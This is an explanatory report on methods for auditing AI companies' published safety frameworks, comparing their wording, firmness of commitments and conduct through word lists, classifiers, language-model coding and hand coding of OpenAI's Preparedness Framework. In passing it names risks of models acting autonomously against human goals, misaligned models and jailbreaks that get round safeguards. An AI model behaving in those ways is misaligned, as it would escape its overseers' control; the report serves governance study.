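# Auditing AI Safety Policies: Methods for Comparing What They Say, What They Commit To and What Companies Do

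## Safety frameworks, and how a statement differs from a commitment and a duty

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company publishes how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Within a few pages, a framework can describe current practice, express a hope, set out a plan and make a firm promise. Several governments now attach legal duties to such documents as well. Anyone who wants to check a company against its framework first has to distinguish the descriptions, hopes, plans, promises and legal duties.

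### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve frameworks and sorts their contents under nine headings. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, accountability arrangements and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned parameters that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Nine set thresholds, which are levels of capability that require new safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The least common element, found in seven, is a plan for drawing out everything a model can do during testing, so that a poor test doesn't make the model look less capable than it is. METR counted whether each element was present, not how firmly the company had promised it.

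There is a fair amount of agreement on which risks to cover. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in ways nobody intended. The Forum also describes two kinds of threshold, applied in sequence. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further protection. The company then uses a deployment threshold to decide whether the model, with its new safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company fix its response to a danger that does not exist yet, without paying for the safeguards years too early.

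OpenAI's treatment of cybersecurity shows the form at work. Version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. One way to reach "Critical" is for a model, equipped with tools but with no human help, to find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. In that case, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, the instruction is to "halt further development". (The instruction stands in a column that OpenAI heads "guidelines", a small example of how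 hard it can be to tell the strength of a promise.)

The framework also gives three groups within OpenAI a role in decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

This clause has already come close to applying. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", so whoever decides how to treat that difference also decides whether the halt applies. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting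 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the wording quoted here is from the April 2025 version.

### From pledges to frameworks to laws

Frameworks grew out of looser promises. In 2023 the US government obtained a set of eight pledges from AI companies, which the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* sets out in full. The companies undertook to:

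- red-team their models, that is, attack them deliberately to find faults
- work toward sharing information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- prioritise research on risks to society
- build systems that address society's greatest challenges

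Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's own best at the time. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. None of the pledges required a company to set thresholds or to plan what it would do if a model crossed one.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks later that year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had each agreed to write one. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text of the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company was to publish its framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and assign roles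 and resources for doing so. In the extreme case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments also include a requirement, very useful to an auditor, that outsiders or insiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company may change its approach, provided that it explains the change in public.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By March 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's first edition of *Common Elements* that year. As of December 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no such framework, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

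Companies keep revising these documents. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, according to the dates in METR's *Published company policies* and the policy's own changelog. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A finding about "Meta's framework" therefore means little unless it gives the version and date.

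Those deadlines come from laws that refer to frameworks directly, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar measures in New York and Illinois. Some companies have responded with a second document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so regulators may be reading a different document from the framework that journalists quote.

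### Three kinds of sentence

A statement is anything written in a policy, including descriptions, values and hopes. For example, OpenAI writes in the introduction to its framework, "We are constantly refining our practices and advancing the science." This may well be true, but no particular act or omission would show that OpenAI had broken it.

A commitment is a statement of who will do what, and under which conditions, that is clear enough for a reader to recognise a breach. In the version of its framework that METR excerpted in December 2025, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If Meta had continued anyway, an observer with the right information could have identified the breach, but the sentence alone would not have given anyone outside Meta's management the power to stop development.

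A commitment is a binding provision if someone outside the company's management can enforce it. Under SB 53, a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, and adds that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation. Compliance depends heavily on the framework's wording, because a company that has written only that it "may" do something complies whether or not it does it.

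The verb is a useful but unreliable clue to the category. In the 2023 White House text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is too vague for anyone to check. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", yet one of those goals, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), begins "We will establish". The goal was to have a method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027, and the method had to match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. The goal is worded as a commitment, but the policy that governs it makes it an aim. An auditor should record both readings, since a coder who sees only the roadmap will overstate how much Anthropic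 has promised. The policy's label was also a poor guide to the company's conduct, since Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

### A grammar for taking sentences apart

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI companies wrote policies. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed a syntax for the sentences by which people govern one another, with five parts: who the sentence applies to, whether they must, may or must not act, what the act is, when the sentence applies, and what happens if someone doesn't comply. A sentence with all five is a rule. Without the consequence it is a norm, and without the "must", "may" or "must not" as well it is a shared strategy, a description of what people in a group generally do. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) repeats an example of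 Ostrom's, in which villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. This is a rule, but without the fine it would be a norm.

According to Watkins and Westphal, a sanction counts as an "or else" only if people decided on it collectively, another rule or norm backs the threat, and someone has the task of watching for violations. Bad publicity that might follow a broken promise does not qualify.

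The table takes apart Meta's sentence about stopping development and a discretionary sentence from OpenAI's framework, with the Californian duty beside them for comparison.

| Part | Meta | OpenAI | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Meta | OpenAI | A large frontier developer |
| Must or may | "will" | "may decide to" | "shall" |
| Does what | Stops development and takes listed measures | Monitors a capability as a Tracked or Research Category | Writes, publishes and complies with a framework |
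| When | A model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | OpenAI determines that the capability presents a real risk of severe harm | While it has frontier models that the law covers |
| Or else | None stated | None stated | A fine |

Meta's sentence is firm, but its "when" implicitly depends on two decisions: someone has to assess that the model has reached the threshold, and someone has to conclude that mitigation has failed. OpenAI's sentence specifies an actor, an act and a condition, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything, because even after finding a real risk of severe harm the company only "may decide" to monitor it. The halt on development applies to Tracked Categories, so this firm commitment depends on a discretionary step. The next paragraph of OpenAI's framework is much firmer. It lists five criteria and states that the company treats a capability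 as a Tracked Category if the risk meets them. The two passages imply different amounts of discretion, so a reader who coded only one of them would misjudge the policy.

Small changes of wording also become easier to see. In a draft from early 2025, xAI referred to thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage safety. The later version that METR excerpted refers to procedures "that xAI may utilize", which specifies who may use them but still does not oblige xAI to do so.

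The last row of the table shows the usual pattern. The Seoul text is explicitly voluntary and attaches no penalty to any of its eight paragraphs. The White House text has no penalties either, so in Crawford and Ostrom's terms, even the firmest promises in these documents are norms. Discretion clauses loosen them further. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about actions as serious as pausing development, often without making clear who would make the final decision.

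However, an empty last row does not prove that a company can break its word without consequence. Watkins and Westphal report that Basurto and colleagues applied the grammar to two pieces of American legislation and classified most of the sentences as norms, because they counted sanctions only where the text stated them. Statutes often put their penalties in a separate section, as SB 53 does, so an auditor has to look for the "or else" in other clauses and other documents. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique with nearly the same title as the original, argues that some "or else" can be assumed behind almost any such sentence, except those describing routine behaviour, which blurs the line between norm and rule. The objection has some force for safety frameworks, since a company that drops a promise may lose staff, customers or a regulator's goodwill. But those losses are uncertain,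 and nobody has the job of imposing them. For an audit, the narrower test of whether an identifiable outsider can enforce the promise is more useful.

Applying the grammar also takes judgement. Watkins and Westphal used it on interviews with people restoring woodland around Chicago. On a trial portion of the material, they agreed about 80 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

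### Three gaps

The gap between words and commitment is the difference between how much a company writes about safety and how much it promises. xAI's "may utilize" and most language about values and missions widen this gap because they don't commit the company to anything.

A company's conduct differs from its commitment when it promises something checkable and does something else. Six Seoul signatories had promised to publish a framework by the French summit but had not done so by December 2025. Checking this takes only a list of signatories and a search of company websites. But most promises concern tests, security controls and internal decisions, which outsiders cannot observe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own study, because what a company documents may not reflect what it does.

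Even if a company does what it promised, its conduct may not make anyone safer. Anthropic raised this concern about its own earlier policy. In version 3.4, the company argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they can all lower their standards together. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The dispute depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, which auditors cannot determine by reading frameworks.

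Each auditing method suits some of these gaps better than others. Four methods address the gap between words and commitment. Text-as-data analysis uses a computer to turn many documents into counts and labels. In hand coding, people judge what each sentence permits. Legal close reading examines what a single clause commits a company to and who could enforce it. Scorecards grade written frameworks against a fixed list of criteria. Commitment trackers follow the gap between commitment and conduct as far as public evidence allows, and compliance audits examine it inside the company, using records that outsiders never see. Outcome audits and incident studies address the gap between conduct and safety, and sometimes uncover a broken commitment.

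## Counting and classifying the words by computer

An analyst might use text-as-data analysis to find out how much of a safety framework consists of firm promises, or whether that share fell between two versions. The hard part is deciding what to count and then getting a program to recognise it.

### From documents to a percentage

The analyst first collects the documents, with a date for every version. The choice of documents affects the result. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, note that AGORA, the archive that holds the Seoul commitments, typically leaves out general laws that happen to affect AI. A risk that looks neglected in the archive may therefore fall under an older law that never mentions AI. An analyst of company policies can make a similar mistake by collecting a company's framework without the documents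 around it. Anthropic's roadmap goals look like promises unless the collection also includes the policy in which the company calls them "public goals".

A program then extracts the text and splits it into sentences. Extraction can lose the layout of a PDF, so the text may no longer show, for instance, that OpenAI's instruction to halt development appears under the heading "guidelines". Splitting can also separate a permission from its conditions if it breaks a list after the words "but only if". Some researchers avoid this by working with paragraphs. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of climate reporting by US-listed companies, uses classifiers trained on paragraphs, which cannot be applied directly to a whole report. A paragraph preserves more context than a sentence, but it gets a single label even if it contains one promise and three descriptions.

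Each sentence then receives labels for modality, actor, condition and specificity. The first three follow Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. The fourth is a judgement about whether the sentence gives enough detail for a reader to recognise a breach.

Modality and specificity have to be combined, because a sentence can be firm without being specific, and vice versa. "We will always act responsibly" is firm but vague, while "We may test each new model for thirty days" is specific but commits nobody to anything. If a framework has 200 sentences, of which 60 are firm, 50 are specific and 24 are both, the relevant figure is 24 out of 200, or 12 percent.

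### Word lists, tried on four sentences

The simplest way to assign the labels is with a word list. The analyst decides that "shall", "must" and "will" indicate a firm sentence and that "may", "can" and "could" indicate a weak one, and a program searches for them. Anyone can inspect the list, rerun the search and get the same result.

Researchers also combine word lists with other measures. *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (2023) used a list of legal hedging phrases alongside classifiers for sentiment, specificity and commitment to find companies that mislead the public about their environmental record. The study weighted the four measures using a regression on ten examples labelled by experts. Ten examples are very few for estimating four weights, and replacing one or two could change the formula considerably.

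Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a simple word list can fail. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), which codes by hand what the framework permits, quotes the four sentences below. "SAG" is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

| Wording in the framework | Label from the word list | What the sentence does |
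|---|---|---|
| "The SAG will strive to recommend" actions that are targeted and non-disruptive | Firm ("will") | States an aim |
| OpenAI Leadership "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations | Weak ("can") | Gives management a power |
| "The Board may reverse a decision" where necessary | Weak ("may") | Gives the board a power over management |
| OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system, "but only if" it meets certain conditions | Weak ("could") | Gives a permission, with limits that OpenAI could breach |

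The program labels the first sentence firm because it contains "will", but "will strive" only obliges the group to try to recommend something suitable, not to succeed. Adding "strive to", "aim to" and "seek to" to the list of weak phrases fixes this error. However, a stronger verb would not necessarily make the policy safer, because the group is striving to disrupt as little as possible while still mitigating severe risks. Firmer wording would oblige it to limit disruption as well as to mitigate those risks.

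The next two sentences get the same label but have nearly opposite effects. One lets management overrule its safety advisers, and the other lets the board overrule management. An analyst who counts both as hedging will miss that deleting the "may" that gives the board this power would weaken the framework.

The last sentence comes closest to a commitment. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim. A reader who learned that the company had lowered its safeguards without saying so could identify the breach. However, the only verb in the main clause that the program can use to classify the sentence is "could".

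The word list and a careful reader each identify one of the four sentences as firm, but they are different sentences. An analyst who compared only the totals would see 25 percent for both and conclude that the list worked.

Labelling the actor is no easier. "OpenAI Leadership" sounds like a group, but the framework defines it as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Coggins and colleagues also quote a sentence under which the board's safety committee "will be given visibility into processes". A word list would count that sentence as firm too, although it doesn't name anyone who has to provide the visibility.

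### Checking the labels against people

An analyst should compare automatic labels with human ones before trusting them. Two people independently label the same sample of sentences using written definitions, then discuss their disagreements and agree on a final set of labels. The sample should come from documents that were not used to build the list or train the classifier, because testing on those documents would not show how well the program labels new text.

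The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a program each label 100 sentences as firm or not firm. They agree that 20 are firm and 60 are not, so observed agreement is 0.80. Of the other 20, the program alone labels 15 as firm and the person alone labels 5 as firm. The person has therefore labelled 25 percent of the sentences firm and the program 35 percent. They would agree by chance on "firm" 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the time and on "not firm" 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875 of the time, for a total chance agreement of 0.575. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53.

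The correction matters most when one label is rare. If only 10 sentences in 100 are firm, a program that labels every sentence "not firm" agrees with the person 90 percent of the time but has a kappa of zero. For the same reason, the 80 percent agreement that Watkins and Westphal reached on their interviews is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

The word list and the reader agree on two of the four OpenAI sentences. Chance agreement is 0.625, so kappa is −0.33. Four sentences are far too few for a serious estimate, but the negative value means that the two agree less often than expected by chance, which could not be seen from their matching totals.

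Kappa counts both kinds of mistake equally, but an auditor may care more about one of them. Researchers therefore often report precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of the program's "firm" labels that are right. In the example of 100 sentences, the program labeled 35 sentences firm and 20 of those labels were right, so precision is 57 percent. Recall is the share of the truly firm sentences that the program found. The person found 25 firm sentences and the program found 20 of them, so recall is 80 percent. The F1 score combines the two into one number, here 67 percent, but precision and recall are more useful separately if the main worry is overstating a company's promises.

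### Trained classifiers and the climate precedent

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a list. The closest established precedent for auditing safety frameworks this way comes from finance, where Julia Bingler and co-authors have used a model called ClimateBERT to study what companies write about climate change. Its developers began with a small general-purpose language model trained to predict missing words in ordinary text. They continued this training on climate writing, using over two million paragraphs according to *ClimateBert* (2021). About half came from news and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. They then trained the model on examples labelled by people so that it could label new text.

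The first study, *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* by Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, examined six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that had publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), whose 2017 recommendations set out what firms should tell investors about climate risk. The researchers used a model whose training data included more than 17,000 labelled sentences on climate risk and over 300,000 general sentences from annual reports. Disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between the release of the recommendations and 2020, mostly in governance and risk management. Disclosure of strategy, metrics and targets, which investors need most, stayed particularly low in every sector except energy and utilities.

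The task force had estimated a rise of 6.0 points. It also covered non-supporters, which may explain part of the difference, but it used a yes-or-no test as well, in which one relevant sentence can count as much as ten pages. METR's comparison of frameworks also records whether an element is present, so it could show companies converging even if some had added very little.

The second study dealt more directly with firm and empty promises. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) introduced a "cheap talk index", the number of non-specific climate commitments in a company's annual report divided by the number of all its climate commitments. A report with 40 commitments, 10 of them non-specific, scores 0.25. According to their summary for investors, they applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 1,543 large companies.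 Between 2010 and 2020, the number of commitments rose by nearly 20 percent, while the ratio of non-specific commitments to those with specific targets rose by almost 80 percent.

Bingler and colleagues also tested whether the index was related to anything outside the reports. In the regressions in their slides, the index was about 0.06 lower at companies that the investor group Climate Action 100+ had singled out for pressure, or about 0.04 lower once the model accounted for the companies' finances. It was between 0.03 and 0.04 higher at companies that supported the TCFD. There was no statistically significant difference at companies that had set a target through the Science Based Targets initiative, whose scheme involves outside verification. These associations may not be causal. Climate Action 100+ chose its targets, and those companies may have differed from the others in ways that the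 regressions missed.

From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster, but the slides show no significant relationship over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. Even so, the researchers could compare the companies' words with emissions data. AI companies publish no single safety figure that could be used in the same way.

The classifier's test results for recognising specific commitments are discouraging. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) collected them in *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey of 61 works. For commitments and actions, ClimateBERT had an F1 score of 81 percent, against 75 to 76 percent for simple models based on individual words. For specificity it scored 77 percent, against 75 percent. People also had trouble labelling specificity, with agreement of only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works with any number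 of labellers. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The cheap talk index depends on this label, so its value for any single company is not very reliable. Random errors partly cancel out across 14,584 reports, so the broad trend could still be right. But if companies changed how they wrote about climate during the decade and the classifier responded to the style, that systematic error would not cancel out, and some of the increase would be an artefact.

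The commitment label applies to any paragraph that contains either a target for the future or an action already taken. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), which still uses the dataset to test newer models, nevertheless describes the label as a way of telling pledges apart from measures that companies have implemented. An analyst of safety frameworks would need that distinction, but the original definition would give the same label to a promise such as "We will test every model" and a report of past action such as "We tested this model in March."

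A classifier built for one subject may also fail on another. Calamai and colleagues list results for a model trained to detect pledges and tested on finding environmental claims in company reports. Its F1 score was 26 percent, compared with 34 percent for random guessing and 85 percent for the best model trained for the task. The test was harsh, since claims and pledges are not quite the same thing, but the result is still a good reason to label several hundred framework sentences before applying ClimateBERT to safety frameworks.

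Classification is also harder when the relevant sentences are rare. In another experiment in the survey, a model identifying types of climate risk scored 60 percent when every sentence concerned such a risk, but 36 percent when the researchers mixed in other sentences in realistic proportions. A framework may contain only two or three sentences about halting development, and those are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

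### Language models as coders

An analyst using a general-purpose language model can skip the training. The analyst puts the definitions in a prompt, and the model returns a label for each sentence, along with the phrase it based the label on. Calamai and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, now several generations old, identified emissions targets this way with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 96 percent for a version of ClimateBERT trained for the task. A language model can also interpret "will" and "strive" together, which the word list could not do.

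The largest application to AI policy is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Governance Mapping project, which classified more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the risks and economic sectors they cover. According to Hung and colleagues, the project compared several language models with expert reviewers on six documents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best, and used it for the rest. The model gave a document a score of 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it described measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. The instructions sensibly specified that a document that merely set up a governance structure did not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explained how such structures might fail.

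Hung and colleagues used the scores of 684 US federal documents to distinguish breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those documents that get the top score of 3 for it. Far more documents mentioned security, robustness and governance than environmental harm or the risks of many AI systems interacting. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it got the top score.

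The study measures how much attention documents give to risks, as its authors acknowledge. Its collection includes proposed laws as well as enacted ones, so a bill that never passed can score as highly as a law in force. The top score of 3 also requires detail but not obligation, so a detailed procedure that an agency "may" follow could earn it. An auditor who used this rubric on company frameworks would learn which risks the frameworks discuss, but would need a separate label for how firmly the companies promise to act. The auditor would also need a larger check against experts. The study's check covered six documents and 24 risks, and its 144 judgements may include no positive example of a risk that few documents mention.

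Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, scored policies for their emphasis on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed the method on 91 policies and then tried it on a larger collection. The scores show how closely a policy matches each goal, not whether it would work. They built a separate instrument because, they warn, the outputs of commercial language models vary with the prompt and the model, and the values built into those outputs are rarely visible. An analyst who uses a chatbot instead can deal with part of this by recording the exact model and prompt, running the labelling several times and reporting how often the labels change. It also helps to remove company names from the text, because a model may have absorbed a company's reputation during training.

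Few automated studies of the companies' own frameworks appear to exist. The earlier work that Stelling and colleagues review consists of descriptive comparisons and assessments that use scores, ratings or qualitative judgement. One likely reason is the small number of frameworks. A person can read all twelve that METR compared, and twelve is too few for the kind of regression that Bingler and colleagues ran on thousands of annual reports.

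### Where the counts mislead

Labeling every sentence correctly can still misrepresent a policy, because the meaning of a sentence often depends on another part of the document. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches "High", but the sentence about rivals allows the company to adjust the level of those safeguards. A program that takes one sentence at a time will label the requirement firm and miss the exception. Current language models can process a whole framework at once, so an analyst can ask for every passage that qualifies a given promise. This approach helps only if the exception is in a document the analyst has collected.

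Definitions narrow a promise in much the same way. OpenAI writes of mitigating "risks of severe harm", but its framework defines severe harm as only mass casualties or enormous economic damage. A person or classifier that reads the sentence without the definition will overestimate its scope.

Document length distorts both counts and percentages. A framework with 20 firm sentences out of 100 scores 20 percent. If the company adds 100 sentences of background, the score falls to 10 percent, though the company has withdrawn nothing. Raw counts favour whoever writes most. In one study that Calamai and colleagues summarise, companies that had broken environmental rules published longer, more positive and less readable reports than companies with clean records. The cheap talk index avoids the problem of background text by counting only commitments, but a company can lower its index without promising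 anything new. For example, a company with ten specific and ten vague commitments can lower its index from 0.50 to 0.33 by deleting five of the vague ones. Publishing the number of firm and specific sentences next to the percentage is safer.

Drafting style also affects the scores. Laws use "shall", companies tend to prefer "will", and many policies use the plain present tense. In OpenAI's framework, the board's safety committee "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions. This could be a description or a promise, and it contains no verb from the usual list. Companies that now write compliance documents for SB 53 may adopt more of the law's vocabulary, which would raise their scores even if they made no new commitments. An analyst can reduce this effect by comparing laws with laws and frameworks with frameworks.

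Companies that know how their policies are scored can word them to score better. Bingler and colleagues prefer a trained model to keywords partly because research by Cao and co-authors found that corporations adjust their wording to suit the algorithms that process it. But changes in wording can also affect trained models. Calamai and colleagues describe a test in which swapping characters or words changed how classifiers labelled green claims, which suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on particular words. A company could replace "may" with "will endeavour to" and improve its score without committing to anything more. Keeping the word list or prompt secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent anyone from checking the results. Publishing the method and having people read a fresh sample of sentences each year seems the better compromise.

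### Following a policy through its versions

The program's errors matter less when the analyst compares a policy with its own earlier versions. A company's drafting habits usually carry over from one version to the next, so a mistake the program makes in both has little effect on the difference between them. Such comparisons are also needed. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they point out that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of standards.

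To compare two versions of a policy, a program matches each sentence in the new version with the most similar sentence in the old one. It then lists the sentences the company added, removed or rewrote, and marks those whose labels have changed. Anthropic's nine versions require eight comparisons between consecutive versions, which are tedious for a person but take a computer moments. The computer also applies the same rule every time. A person then reads the marked passages and decides whether each change matters.

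The labels determine which changes the program detects. xAI revised its wording from procedures that "could be used" to procedures "that xAI may utilize". Both versions have weak modality, so a count of firm sentences would stay the same, but the label for the actor would change because only the second names xAI. A company can also raise a threshold without changing the rest of the sentence. The new version would permit more risk but be just as firm and specific as the old one. The program should therefore also flag every changed number or definition, even in sentences whose labels stay the same.

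## Coding by hand what a policy permits and how it frames safety

Reviewers need a consistent way to describe the passages a program has flagged. Researchers use affordance analysis to work out what a document lets particular people do, and critical discourse analysis to study how its language presents the company that wrote it.

### Codes borrowed from the study of objects

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular user. The idea comes from ecological psychology, and designers later adopted it. Coggins and colleagues illustrate it with a football, which leads to a game only if someone finds it, knows how to play and lives among people who also want to play. They treat version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an object with affordances. They code its clauses using a model that Jenny Davis, a co-author of the paper, developed with J. B. Chouinard.

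The model has six codes, which the table illustrates with cars and roads.

| Code | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The object prompts an action that the user can decline | A car chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt |
| Demand | The user cannot proceed without the action | A car will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt |
| Encourage | The object makes an action easier | A wide, straight road makes it easy to drive fast |
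| Discourage | The object makes an action harder but still possible | A speed bump |
| Refuse | The object rules an action out | A locked barrier |
| Allow | The object leaves an action open without pushing either way | A junction where drivers may turn left or right |

Demands and refusals are the strongest codes because users cannot work around them. The model also includes three conditions: whether people know an action is possible, whether they have the skill to take it, and whether their institution and culture accept it.

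The coder picks an actor, quotes a clause and records how it affects that actor. Coggins and colleagues did this for the three parties that make decisions under the framework: the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

### Who decides under the framework

According to its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before release and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose different conditions.

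The recommendation goes to Leadership (the chief executive or a designate), which makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair, appoints its members to one-year terms, and is responsible for resourcing the work. Proposed changes to the framework follow the same route, so the chief executive can approve a new version as well as decide cases under the existing one. The board's committee can review Leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

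The balance of power is especially clear in a sentence where OpenAI writes that Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" and that the SAG cannot "filibuster". Coggins and colleagues code this sentence as "allow" for Leadership, because the chief executive may go ahead without the group, and as "refuse" for the SAG, because the advisers cannot block the decision. Under the word list in the previous section, the sentence would have counted as weak because it contains "can". Coding it separately for each actor shows that it leaves the chief executive free to decide by denying the advisers a veto.

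However, the coding slightly overstates what the text permits. Coggins and colleagues write that the sentence allows Leadership to bypass "risk evaluations", but the sentence mentions only the advisory group's participation in decisions. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes that every covered model undergoes the automated tests before deployment, so a chief executive could decide without the advisers and still have the test results.

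### What the study found

To measure the framework's scope, Coggins and colleagues compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI prioritises evaluation in three categories (cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure), and coded each as a request for some evaluation. In another three, including AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, they found requests for research only. They coded the remaining 18 as "allow" and found no demands in any category.

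The total of three depends on the repository's categories. OpenAI also tracks three areas of risk, but they do not match the three MIT categories one to one. Biological and chemical weapons share a single MIT category with cyberattacks, while AI self-improvement counts towards both of the others. The 24 categories also include environmental harm, AI welfare and unequal performance across groups, which a policy on mass casualties was never meant to cover. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and other problems outside the framework. A company could raise its total by promising a brief test for each category, without strengthening its existing promises.

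The gaps within the weapons category are more revealing because the framework is about this kind of harm. OpenAI promises research but no systematic evaluation for nuclear and radiological weapons. Coggins and colleagues found no promise of either for lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

Coggins and colleagues also point out that the chief executive can reject the advisers' recommendations, and that the framework does not guarantee the advisers independence, resources or time. They conclude that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They add that the chief executive co-leads the board committee meant to oversee these decisions, but they rely on OpenAI's original announcement of the committee in 2024. OpenAI reorganised the committee in September of that year, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it.

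### Whether a document can demand anything

Coggins and colleagues find no demands in the framework partly because they consider it "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That reason would apply to any policy, since a document cannot physically stop anyone, even though a car can be built so that it won't start. By this argument, a framework that required three outside laboratories to approve every release would still only "request" their approval, and a statute would only "request" compliance if the coder ignored the courts.

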